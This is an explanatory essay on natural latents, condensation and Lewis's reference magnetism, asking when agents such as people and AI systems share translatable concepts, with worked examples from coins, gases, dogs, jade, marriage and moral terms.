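In the paper's example, Carol thinks a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips the coin 1,000 times, computes the median (heads or tails, whichever came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell check this figure with a rough argument. The first median is hard to guess only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens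 about 6 percent of the time and leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty.

They use 0.058 as the error for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. If we count the errors separately, the first is zero and the bound falls to 0.058. For a yes/no quantity, an average uncertainty of 0.12 bits means the best guess is wrong at most 6 percent of the time.

The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't come close to mediating. In Carol's model the two batches share about 3.9 bits, and the median accounts for less than one of them. A finer summary, such as the bias rounded to one decimal place, would leave less shared information unexplained. But it would have more borderline cases in which the two batches point to different values, so its redundancy errors would be larger.

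Since these errors are averages, they can hide rare failures. If a theft happens on one day in 1,000, someone with no other information has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether one happened today, because the answer is almost always no. Bob's latent could therefore contain no information about thefts and still satisfy a guarantee of 0.058 bits.

### Latents with noise attached

The last latent in the table, (S, C), consists of the shared bit and an irrelevant coin toss. Neither observation reveals the toss, so the latent isn't redundant. But it meets the weaker condition that once we know X₁, X₂ gives no further information about the latent, and vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies mediation and this weaker condition a stochastic natural latent. They call it deterministic if each observation also determines it.

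A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggested an everyday example, in which the temperature of a room affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror. If you know whether the mirror is foggy, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, though you still don't know the temperature exactly. Another reader noted that this works only if the mirror fogs at about the same temperatures that give you goosebumps. The deterministic latent is then whether the temperature is in that range.

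This difference matters for translation because if Alice uses (S, C) and Bob uses S with a different coin toss attached, neither can work out the other's latent. But stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, since a researcher needs only to find three variables such that each mediates between the other two. It would therefore help to know that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too.

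When the conditions hold exactly, there is always a latent that each observation determines and that still mediates between them. Neither observation adds information about the original latent once the other is known, so an observer who sees only X₁ and one who sees only X₂ assign the same probabilities to its values. Each observation therefore determines these probabilities, which makes them redundant. They also mediate, because once we know them, the actual value of the latent gives no further information about the observations, so X₁ and X₂ are as independent as they would be if we knew that value. For (S, C), the probabilities are either "S is certainly 0 and C is a toss-up" or "S is certainly 1 and C is a toss-up", which is the same information as S.

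The approximate case was much harder. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof and, in August 2025, published one of their own. It relied on a step from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, in which they replaced the original latent with a new one, drawn at random from the original latent's probability distribution given only X₂. They believed they had shown that this kept the redundancy errors small. In October 2025 Gillen and Harwood showed that they were wrong, as Lorell (2025) reported in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Lorell proved there that the step works with a different measure of error, but this was not enough to restore the result.

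In August 2026 Lorell completed a new proof with the help of AI models, now linked from the original post. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, and any latent, some function of the observations has a total deterministic error of at most C times the latent's total stochastic error, where C is the same number in every case. The total deterministic error is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors, and the stochastic total uses the weaker condition in place of redundancy. The first proof gave C = 1,771, compared with 9 in the failed proof. Others then reduced it to 96, and the result also extends to more than two observations, with a bound that depends on how many there are. The smallest C for which the two-observation result holds is at least 1.948, and Lorell's numerical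 tests suggest that it is about 2.

The example of two bits that agree 90 percent of the time is consistent with a small constant C. The hidden bit Z has a total stochastic error of about 0.34 bits, and the best function of the observations has a total deterministic error of 0.47 bits, 1.4 times as much. But a proof with C = 96 gives a useful bound only when the stochastic errors are tiny. If they add up to 0.001 bits, there is a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.096 bits. If they add up to 0.02 bits, the bound is 1.9 bits. That is useless for a pair of yes/no observations, which share at most 1 bit, because a constant latent would have a total error of at most 1 bit.

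It also matters that the theorem adds up the errors, because a stochastic latent can have much smaller redundancy errors than any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well. Take the two correlated bits again, and suppose a latent reveals X₁ one time in 100 and is blank otherwise. It mediates slightly better than a constant does, and its redundancy error in the weaker sense is only 0.005 bits. Any function of the observations that mediates as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, which is about 100 times as large. We can make this ratio as large as we like by choosing a latent that reveals X₁ even less often.

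The 2025 mistake did not affect the translation theorems, because Wentworth and Lorell state them for deterministic latents. But until the new proof closed the gap, finding a stochastic natural latent was no reason to expect a translatable one nearby. It now is, as long as the errors are small enough.

### How unique a natural latent is

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same two observations, each latent is a function of the other, so the latents can differ only in how they label their values. In the example with the shared bit, Alice might use S while Bob uses 1 − S. When the conditions hold only approximately, knowing one latent leaves a little uncertainty about the other. If both have a mediation error of 0.01 bits and redundancy errors of 0.02 bits, that uncertainty is at most 0.05 bits.

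If a natural latent has ten possible values, there are 3,628,800 ways to match Alice's labels with Bob's, the same as the number of Putnam's interpretations for ten objects. Alice and Bob can fix the whole matching by comparing labels in nine cases, each with a different value. By contrast, the vault owner's 100 labels in the earlier example left the answer open in each of the other 924 states.

The theorem doesn't require Bob's latent to be natural. If it isn't, the translation goes only one way: Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but his may contain a great deal that hers leaves out. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard that function is to compute. For example, if Bob's latent is all the raw data in X₁, Alice's latent is f₁(X₁), and someone still has to find f₁.

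A natural latent may also contain several human concepts at once. Two patches of a spinning gear share both its speed and its temperature, so the natural latent over the patches is the pair (speed, temperature). The pair (speed × temperature, temperature) contains the same information, because each pair can be calculated from the other, so the theorem treats them as equal. The theorem therefore does not support the part of the Universality Hypothesis on which learners use speed and temperature and ignore their mixtures.

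Other observations can separate temperature from speed. Two gears that turn independently inside the same hot machine share a temperature but not a speed, so temperature alone is the natural latent over that pair. Someone who hears "hot" beside one gear can't tell from the theorem whether it means temperature, speed or some mixture, but hearing it beside both gears would help.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. They acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words go with which latents, over which parts of the world. Alice's guarantee applies only once both agents have settled on the same X₁ and X₂.

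## What the proof assumes about observations and agents

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, that they divide the world in the same way, that their latents mediate, and that a natural latent exists. Each of these assumptions can fail.

### Agents that make different predictions

Wentworth and Lorell require the agents to agree about X₁ and X₂, but not about anything else. If the agents disagree about X₁ and X₂, a latent that is exactly natural in Alice's model may split into several quantities in Bob's.

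Suppose Alice judges rings by their color (X₁) and by an acid test (X₂). She thinks that half of all rings are gold, that gold rings are yellow and pass the test, and that other rings do neither. In her model, "gold" is a natural latent with no error. Bob knows about brass, so he thinks that 45 percent of rings are yellow and pass, 5 percent are yellow and fail, and 50 percent do neither. In his model, being yellow and passing the test are different quantities, and Alice's "gold" could be either one. If his latent mediates exactly, the theorem guarantees only that it determines the color to within 0.24 bits. Alice would calculate a bound of zero bits, because she can use only her own probabilities.

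This is probably the normal situation between people and a capable AI, since people want the AI for its better predictions. Friedl and colleagues point out that an AI with a more precise model may guess the shape and distance of objects much better than a person with the same view. One agent may also observe what another can only infer. For example, Neptune was a latent for most astronomers, but Johann Galle could see it through his telescope.

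### Systems that leave something out

Bob's latents must also explain everything that the two observations have in common. If the observations share one bit and his latents leave 0.1 bits of it unexplained, he can still infer the shared bit with an error rate of at most 5 percent. If his latents explain none of it, the theorem guarantees nothing.

A system with narrow goals may have no reason to explain everything. The LessWrong post *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game on a board of 36 black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. The score is the number of black pixels in the top half plus the number of white pixels in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for every pixel, but one that has to be short will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A third program,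 just as short, sees the same board but scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the middle, so it will probably use "edge" and "middle" instead.

The post concludes that two systems share abstractions only if they have similar sensors, environments, physical limits and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a tarantula won't form the concept "Bulgaria" however much it is exposed to information about the country. The post argues that if the natural abstraction hypothesis needs all these conditions, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical abstractions.

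Wentworth replied that only the environment has to be mostly the same. Different sensors make convergence harder, so systems must be more capable to converge, but people came to use the concepts of infrared and radio waves without being able to see either. He accepted that a lack of convergence between systems with different goals would count against the hypothesis, so long as fairly general abilities are useful for those goals and the systems acquire them. On his view, weaker systems use some of the natural abstractions and very capable systems can use nearly all. A system could avoid them by simulating the world in enormous detail, which would be correct but require a great deal of computation. It could also use categories that don't match the world, which would take little computation but be wrong. He expects reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient to go through natural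 abstractions.

The pixel game is a weak counterexample to this version. If the starting colors are random and independent, one part of the board gives no information about any other, so the only natural latent is a constant. "Top half" and "edge" come from the scoring rules, not from the board. A reader of the post added that if two programs with different goals played on the same board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves.

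But Wentworth's reply makes the hypothesis harder to test, because anyone can dismiss a system that lacks a human concept as not general enough. His prediction that capable systems will not use a continuum of abstractions is easier to check. The theorem about Alice and Bob does not settle the dispute, because it assumes that Bob's latents mediate, which excludes the narrow systems the post describes.

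### Who chooses the observations

Two agents that make the same predictions and have very general abilities can still fail to share a latent if they divide the world differently. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this as an objection to all of Wentworth's definitions of abstraction. Their example is a pair of particles that are always on the same side of some point.

Suppose the two particles are either both around 5 meters to the left or both around 5 meters to the right, with equal probability, and each strays from that spot independently by about a meter, following a bell curve. Let X₁ and X₂ be the particles' positions. We can almost always tell the side from either position, and once we know the side, one position gives no information about the other. The side is therefore a natural latent with a tiny error.

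Physicists often describe such a pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. This description contains the same information, but its two observations are independent. Knowing the distance doesn't help predict the side or the center of mass. The only natural latent is a constant, and Bob could use a constant as his latent because there is no dependence between the observations left to explain. Alice's concept of the side is not a function of Bob's latent, although they agree on every prediction about the particles.

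Wentworth replied that the local and causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it. Nobody has reason to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and an agent's senses would not normally mix them that way. People can still describe each patch in different ways, but if Bob measures X₁ in other units, or relabels its values one for one, all the entropies in the theorem stay the same.

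Jenner doubted that this rules out every reasonable alternative. Describing a large number of particles by their center of mass and their positions relative to it seems reasonable, yet each of those variables depends on particles in many places. Mixing only neighboring variables doesn't avoid the problem either. If Bob mixes each variable with the next one and repeats this on the results many times, his final variables will depend on a large region.

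Locality excludes most of the strange divisions, and researchers who study a similar problem in quantum physics also rely on it. But many local divisions remain, and they have different natural latents. A person standing a few feet from a gear can use its speed to predict what happens nearby, but Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that noise destroys this information long before it reaches another galaxy. The gear's speed is part of the natural latent for two patches of the gear, but not for a patch of the gear and a patch of a distant planet. So Alice and Bob have to agree on sizes and distances as well as on the principle that observations should be local.

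### Whether temperature depends on the observer

Wentworth often uses a gas as his example of abstractions that belong to the world and not to any particular mind. A recent critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis accepts the theorems about natural latents but thinks that even the abstractions in this example depend on an observer's choices. In statistical mechanics, the entropy of a gas measures how many detailed arrangements of molecules are compatible with its large-scale state. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and physicists divide them into cells and count the cells instead. Classical physics does not determine how to draw those cells. According to the critic, different cells can produce different large-scale variables, so the molecules alone do not determine which variables are natural.

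Cell size is not a serious problem for temperature. Changing it adds the same amount to the entropy of every state with the same number of molecules, and temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy.

The critic's other point is more troublesome. If physicists calculate the entropy of a gas from the exact probabilities of all its arrangements, it never increases. It increases only in descriptions that ignore fine detail. This affects whether temperature mediates between two halves of a container of gas. Suppose the gas starts with all its molecules in one corner and then spreads out. An agent who knew the starting probabilities and could calculate without limit would still find an intricate connection between the left and right halves, far beyond what the temperature explains. Temperature is therefore not a natural latent over the two halves for that agent, though it very nearly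 is for an agent who cannot track the molecules. No realistic agent can track them, so people and AI systems may well agree about temperature, but partly because they share this limitation.

### Translations that are too long or too slow

Even when Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, the theorem does not limit how long the function's description must be or how much computation the function takes.

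Suppose that both observations contain the same 20 random bits, and that Alice's latent is those bits, so it has about a million possible values. Bob uses a natural latent too, but his labels for the values are in random order. Looking up a translation is quick with the full table, but the table takes about 20 million bits to write down. Comparing labels case by case, which took nine cases when there were ten values, now takes about a million.

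Chan, Lang and Jenner give an example in which the function is short but slow. A one-way permutation scrambles a string of bits in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose that Alice's latent is 256 random bits and Bob's latent is the scrambled string. Each determines the other, so the entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's is zero. A short program can recover Alice's latent from Bob's by scrambling every possible string until one matches, but there are about 10⁷⁷ strings to try. People who hope for shared abstractions usually mean that translation will be fairly easy, and Chan, Lang and Jenner doubt that ordinary information theory can express this claim. Wentworth agreed that his results leave out how a system represents its abstractions.

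The scrambled example is less worrying if Bob can use his latent to generate predictions, because he must then have some practical way to unscramble it. Alice's latent is redundant, so she can work it out from X₂. She could ask Bob to generate an X₂ that is likely given his latent, then apply her own function f₂ to it. When the conditions hold exactly, this always gives the right value, and it takes no more computation than one of Bob's predictions plus one of Alice's calculations. But Alice first has to know which part of Bob's internal state is the latent, and Bob has to be able to generate predictions from that part alone.

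Finding where a model stores a latent depends on how the model encodes it. A neural network might spread a latent over thousands of neurons, or store it in a form that linear maps cannot recover. The theorem treats all encodings with the same information as equal, so it gives no reason to expect one over another. It also doesn't establish that a learner with limited data and computing power would find the latent. One reader of Chan, Lang and Jenner's article thought the research needed more learning theory for this reason.

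### When no single latent is natural

If there is no natural latent, as with the two bits that agree 90 percent of the time, Alice has no guarantee that she can translate. She may still be able to. The theorem covers every latent Bob could use, but the actual Bob might happen to use the same one as she does. So the absence of a natural latent doesn't show that a particular AI lacks the human concept.

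Sometimes observations have no exact natural latent because different ones share different things, as with the two gears in the hot machine. If we observe two patches of each gear, anything that every patch reveals is a function of the temperature, and the temperature alone doesn't explain why two patches of the same gear move at the same speed.

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with such cases by allowing many latents and recording which observations each one is about. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If two answers rely on the same facts, those facts should be in one shared notebook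 so that the clerk doesn't fetch them twice.

*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives an example in which a coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen from two on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic is one bit and each word choice is one more, for a total of four bits. The table compares three ways to store them.

| Where the topic is stored | Bits read for word 1 | Bits read for words 1 and 2 | Bits read for all three |
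|---|---|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Once for words 2 and 3, and again with word 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Once for all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Eisenstat calls a set of latents a perfect condensation if it has the lowest possible cost for every set of questions. In this example, storing the topic once for all three words gives a perfect condensation.

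According to *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026), the proof requires that people can reconstruct each observation from the latents about it. They must also be able to work out each latent from any single observation it is about. For example, if the observations are words and the latent is their topic, any one word must be enough to identify the topic. The latents must also satisfy certain independence conditions, so that in this example, once the topic is known, the choice of one word gives no information about the choice of another.

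If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observations, their latents correspond, though not always one to one. Any latent of Alice's, combined with all her latents that are about the same observations and others besides, is a function of the matching group of latents in Bob's model, and vice versa.

In the gears example, Alice might have a latent for the temperature and one for each gear's speed, while Bob has the temperature and, for each gear, speed × temperature. If each patch reveals its temperature and speed exactly, both are perfect condensations. No latent is about more patches than the temperature is, so the temperature forms a bundle on its own, and Alice's and Bob's temperatures must determine each other. A gear's speed is in a bundle with the temperature. Alice can work out the speed from Bob's two latents, but the theorem does not determine whether "fast" means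 speed or speed × temperature. Condensation therefore removes only part of the ambiguity that natural latents leave between the two.

The summary also shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. Anyone with a natural latent can turn it into a condensation with at most twice the error by storing it as the one latent that is about every observation.

Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, and X₃ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of these observations are independent, so no two share any information to store in a common notebook. The clerk has to read three bits to answer all three questions, even though the first two answers determine the third.

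Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes weaker kinds of agreement that apply when both models are almost perfect. If no two shared latents are about nearly the same observations, the latents should match one to one. Otherwise, each latent is still determined by a small set of the other agent's latents.

Eisenstat illustrates the weaker result with a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at a time. One agent might summarize the walk by its position halfway through, then by its positions a quarter and three quarters of the way through, and so on. Another agent might choose slightly different moments. Neither choice is better, and their latents don't match one to one, but a few of one agent's positions are usually enough to estimate any one of the other's. Eisenstat asks whether anyone can prove more in such cases. He also asks how far the analysis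 extends to models of magnets near a critical temperature, where large regions contain smaller regions of the same shapes and no scale stands out, and he wants less artificial examples of almost perfect condensation. In a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) presented an approximate uniqueness theorem as a possible explanation of how people and neural networks come to have corresponding concepts.

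Condensation relaxes the assumption that a single natural latent exists, but Alice and Bob still need to start from the same observations. Demski suggests thinking of the observations as the questions someone cares about, which makes the dependence on the observer explicit. The theory also doesn't count the computation the clerks use to follow instructions, so it doesn't address the problem of slow translations.

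*Elementary condensation* shows how much the choice of observations matters in practice. It scores features taken from language models, treating each word position in a short passage as a separate observation. The method found useful shared concepts in the openings of children's stories, such as one for "once upon a time there was a". It found almost nothing in random web passages, because the third word of one passage has no particular relation to the third word of another. The paper suggests that grammatical units might work better as observations. The experiment did not test whether two good sets of latents agree with each other.

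*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from an agent's total experience instead of a fixed list of observations. It treats a concept as a finite description that has meaning only in relation to that experience, and measures how many extra bits it takes to describe the whole as separate parts. As the experience grows, the best division can change, so concepts may split, merge or get new names. A concept that is right for Alice today may therefore not be right for her after she learns more, even before anyone compares her with Bob. Two agents can share a concept with very little communication if their experiences overlap and they have already abstracted them in similar ways.

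## How the two criteria judge particular concepts

Lewis's naturalness and natural latents both favor some concepts over others, but they rank different things for different purposes.

| | Lewis's naturalness | Natural latents |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Properties and objects that a word might refer to | Variables that might summarize what several observations share |
| What the ranking depends on | Physics alone, through the length of a definition in terms of perfectly natural properties | The probabilities an agent assigns to observations that someone has chosen |
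| Whether it comes in degrees | Yes, a shorter definition makes a property more natural | Yes, smaller errors, in bits, make a latent closer to natural |
| What it is for | Making one referent correct when usage fits several | Guaranteeing translation, and predicting which concepts different learners will share |

The two criteria serve different purposes, so a concept can do well by one and badly by the other without contradiction. They conflict only if someone uses both to choose the meaning of the same word.

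Lewis gave the verdict on electric charge below, and Wentworth and Lorell worked through gases and dogs. The other verdicts are extrapolated from their definitions, and the numbers are invented. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly discussing gases, dogs and coins but very rarely "friendship", "loyalty", "beauty" or "goodness", although much of the debate about AI concerns concepts like these.

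### Charge and temperature

In Lewis's theory, no referent is better than charge, because charge is perfectly natural and needs no definition. Whether charge is a natural latent depends on what an agent observes. Suppose Alice sees the speed and path of an unknown particle in one magnetic field (X₁) and then, at an unrelated speed, in another (X₂). How sharply the particle curves at a given speed depends only on its charge divided by its mass, so the natural latent is that ratio. A deuteron has one unit of charge and two of mass, and an alpha particle has two of charge and four of mass. At the same speed they curve almost identically, so these observations give Alice no reason to distinguish them.

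Other observations do separate charge from mass. In Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment, an electric force holds up a droplet that carries a few extra electrons, and the force depends on their charge but hardly on their mass. Across two such experiments, the electron's charge is the natural latent for someone who doesn't know its value, but for someone who does, it is a constant and contains no information, however basic it is in physics. Lewis's ranking doesn't depend on what instruments people have.

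Whether temperature is a natural latent also depends on the observations. Wentworth and Lorell consider a gas in a piston that exchanges heat and gas with its surroundings. Two separate chunks of this gas share a temperature, a pressure and a density. The ideal gas law determines any one of these from the other two, so any two contain the same information as all three. Two pistons of the same radius that hold different gases share only their pressure if they push against each other, and only their temperature if they are in thermal contact instead.

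Lewis's measure may favor average energy of motion over temperature. The two are proportional in an ordinary gas, and the molecules' average energy of motion has a fairly short definition in terms of mass and speed. Physicists' general definition of temperature, in terms of energy and entropy, also covers magnets and light, but it takes a lot of physics to spell out. If people had only ever talked about gases, both definitions would fit everything they had said, and Lewis's measure would probably favor the shorter one. But atoms keep moving even at absolute zero, more in some solids than in others, so two different solids in contact near absolute zero have the same temperature but different average energies of motion.

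Physicists take "temperature" to mean the natural latent. Lewis's theory can reach the same answer if people also accept that bodies left in contact end up at the same temperature, because such bodies don't always end up with the same average kinetic energy. It would do so through fit, since average kinetic energy has the shorter definition.

### Dogs and jade

"Dog" does reasonably well by both criteria. In Lewis's ranking it belongs with "cat", far below charge but well above most classes. This assumes that "dog" has a physical definition, and Williams worried that "shoe" might not.

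To apply the natural latents criterion to dogs, Wentworth and Lorell treat each large random set of dogs as one observation. A single dog isn't enough to estimate what dogs are generally like, since it may, for example, have three legs. Any set of 1,000 or 10,000 gives a good estimate of the general properties of dogs, and once we know these properties, one set gives little further information about another. These properties include the typical dog genome, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes and which hardly anyone knows. Wentworth and Lorell say it is an open question why people organize their thinking around a latent whose value they mostly don't know.

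This approach also seems circular, because someone needs the concept of a dog to collect the dogs. Wentworth and Lorell answer that dogs form a cluster of similar things. A reader of their explanation objected that a cluster depends on which features we compare, and that we know to compare genomes, fur and barks only because we already understand dogs. The objection has some force, but it would matter less if dogs formed a cluster under almost any large set of features, which seems likely. Lewis's ranking could also help choose the features.

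Even when the features are settled, the natural kinds depend on which observations are chosen. Suppose half of all animal shelters keep only cats and half keep only dogs. All the cats are alike, while half the dogs are poodles and half are beagles. If X₁ is an animal's appearance and X₂ is its DNA, both reveal the breed, so the observations share 1.5 bits. "Dog or cat" accounts for only 1 of these bits, and the natural latent is "cat, poodle or beagle". If X₁ and X₂ are instead two animals from the same shelter, they share a species but not a breed, and "dog or cat" is exactly natural.

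People learn words quickly, which suggests that something narrows the candidate meanings. A one-megabyte image consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for sorting such images into dogs and non-dogs, yet people learn "dog" from about one to five examples. Wentworth and Lorell infer that nearly all the narrowing happens before anyone hears the word, as people notice statistical patterns that others notice too. The speed of learning is good evidence that people share a short list of candidates. It doesn't show that those candidates are natural latents, since people disposed to notice Lewis's more natural properties would learn just as quickly.

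Jade is a harder case. In the 19th century, chemists found that the word covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. "Jadeite or nephrite" has a longer definition than either mineral alone, so naturalness counts against it. If 95% of the pieces people called jade had been nephrite, a length penalty strong enough to exclude fool's gold from "gold" could also have made "jade" mean nephrite alone. But people who learned the chemistry went on calling both minerals jade. As with Europe, we get the right answer by following their considered judgments rather than a strong preference for short definitions.

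The natural latent depends on the tests people use. If color and toughness don't distinguish jadeite from nephrite, the information they share is whether a stone is jade. Density and chemical composition also show which mineral it is, so "jade" is no longer natural over those tests. "Jade" is still a function of the finer latent, and an AI that distinguishes the minerals can easily work out which stones a jeweler would call jade.

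Even a correct translation may not be enough. The writer who applied the model-theoretic argument to ARC's problem imagines a vault in 1763 that holds a lump of jadeite. Its owner doesn't know that jade is two minerals, or that jadeite is the one that matters for human flourishing. A plan would turn the lump into nephrite, the other mineral. If she asks whether the jade will still be in the vault, a reporter that translates "jade" correctly answers yes, and she approves the plan, which destroys what she would have wanted to protect.

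The writer proposes that the reporter check its answer under every way people might refine their concepts. If the answer depends on the refinement, the reporter should add that the answer leaves out details beyond the owner's understanding. This warning would appear more often as the predictor gets further ahead of human science, and the writer admits it is unclear what people should do then.

The reporter also shouldn't simply adopt the refined concepts. Suppose people call moonshine "water" because they can't tell the two apart, and a thief takes a bottle of moonshine and leaves a bottle of H₂O in its place. A reporter that used the chemists' meaning would answer that the water was still there. This would be true in the reporter's language, but the owner would misunderstand it.

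### Chairs, marriage and "easy to understand"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects an AI's concepts to differ from human ones more in some areas than in others. The discussion began when Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, tried to identify the one belief that best explains why they disagree about AI. Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least where it matters. Yudkowsky had earlier written that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

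Wentworth thinks that if the hypothesis failed completely, people could not give an AI instructions or values that kept their meaning, because the translation would be far too long or wouldn't exist. In that case, he would consider a 99 percent chance of doom reasonable. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

Yudkowsky's reply the next day was more moderate than the view Wentworth had described. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons help to predict the natural world. He expects more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and the most in reflective concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. Ease isn't a feature of the environment, and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might sort problems by which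 of seven kinds of method work on them, though he would not be surprised if some mapping to the human concept turned up. So the figure of 10 to 20 percent applies to a stronger claim than the one in his reply.

"Chair" belongs to the middle group. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* doubts that it is a natural abstraction, because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Applying Lewis's measure would require describing the human body as well as the furniture. Whether someone can sit on an object accounts for much of what different people do with it, so for an AI that predicts people's behavior, something close to "chair" is probably a natural latent over that behavior. It would not be a natural latent over the objects' shapes and materials.

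When someone in the discussion of Wentworth's post asked for examples, one reply listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Marriage depends on laws and customs, which are part of the environment of anyone who studies people. Another commenter objected that people weigh religious, legal and traditional views of marriage differently. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple was never married, but the commenter would say they were.

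Neither criterion settles whether "married" means married under civil law or married in the eyes of the Church. Both concepts would need very long definitions in physical terms, and the difference in length, even if someone could measure it, probably wouldn't tell us what the word means. Suppose a town has a civil register and a parish register that each list half the couples as married and agree about 90 percent of couples. Like the two correlated bits, the registers have no exact natural latent. Civil marriage may be very nearly natural over the civil register and people's tax returns, and church marriage over the parish register and what the priest says. An AI could represent both concepts perfectly and would still have to ask the speaker which one they meant.

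"Easy to understand" has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify who must understand. Suppose two large groups of people read the same texts. Each group's average reading time for a text indicates how hard the text is for people, and little else connects the two averages, so difficulty for people is approximately a natural latent over the two groups. An AI that predicts readers' behavior has a reason to represent it. Difficulty for the AI itself is a different variable, which may match difficulty for people on every short, simple text that people have labeled but differ on a very long proof.

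Definition length doesn't clearly favor either variable, since one definition has to describe a human brain and the other a computer. But a commenter pointed out that the reflective examples can be replaced with facts about the speaker. The question of whether *people* will find a plan easy to understand has an ordinary answer that an AI might predict well.

Wentworth took much the same view when he returned to the discussion a year and a half later. He thinks an AI obviously won't use "easy to understand" internally as people do, but "easy for a human to understand" may well be a natural concept for predicting people. Developers could still use such concepts, he thinks, as long as they don't expect the AI to care about them or use them in human ways. He also wants to use strong AI mainly for science and engineering, which need few reflective concepts.

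Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about corrigibility, the tendency of an AI to let people correct it. Yudkowsky considers it heavily reflective. Wentworth now thinks Yudkowsky's description of it is reflective, because it is framed in terms of what an AI would want from another AI that it built while prone to error. The behavior it describes may not be reflective.

Other readers of Wentworth's post thought that an AI could understand people very well even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false. One argued that a system that predicted much more accurately than we do would need a very different ontology but could still model the flawed one people use.

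Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, imagined an AI that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. It could work out, without using any human concepts, which sounds would produce a particular reaction in a person.

A commenter said this would cause trouble when nobody is there to react. While a real person is present, the AI can answer "Would she accept this?" by predicting what she does. Without her, it has to rely on whatever stand-in for her it learned in training, and a stand-in made of quantum fields may extend to new cases very strangely. Someone replied that an AI trained to predict philosophers' books would have plenty of practice at reading opinions out of its simulation. That practice covers opinions people have expressed, but not their reactions to situations nobody has judged.

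### "Morally wrong"

Naturalistic moral realists believe that moral facts are part of the natural world, so "morally wrong" refers to a property much as "gold" does. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged this view with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. In it, people on a distant planet use "wrong" as we do, to condemn actions and decide how to act, but they apply it to somewhat different actions. If words refer to whatever best fits their speakers' usage, "wrong" refers to different properties on the two planets. We could then call an action wrong, they could deny it, and both sides could be correct. Yet most people feel that the two sides disagree.

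"Water" works differently. Putnam earlier imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. If people there call it "water", they are talking about something else, so we aren't disagreeing with them.

Dunaway and McPherson (2016), in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, argue that realists need one theory of reference to explain both the original Twin Earth case and Moral Twin Earth, and that magnetism provides it. Moral words keep their referents through changes in usage that would give many descriptive words new ones. Magnetism can explain this if one moral property is much easier to refer to than its neighbors, while the two liquids called "water" in the original case are about equally easy to refer to.

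Suppose people on each planet judge 100 actions. The property that exactly fits our judgments and the one that exactly fits theirs each have a definition of length 204. A third property fits 90 judgments on each planet and has a definition of length 4. If each unit of length subtracts 0.1 from a property's score, the simple property scores 90 − 0.4 = 89.6 and the exact ones score 100 − 20.4 = 79.6. Both peoples therefore refer to the simple property, so they really disagree, and each is wrong about 10 actions. If each unit subtracts less than 0.05, each planet's word refers to its own exact property, and the two peoples don't really disagree.

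The argument seems to work only if naturalness does more than break ties. If naturalness chose only among properties that fit people's considered judgments equally well, each planet's word would still refer to the property that fits its own people's judgments, unless reflection led both peoples to the same judgments. But a theory that lets naturalness override 10 moral judgments out of 100 may also imply that "Europe" refers to a rectangular region. A defender could answer that people are readier to admit mistakes about ethics than about the borders of Europe. In that case, people's willingness to be corrected would help determine what their words refer to, along with naturalness.

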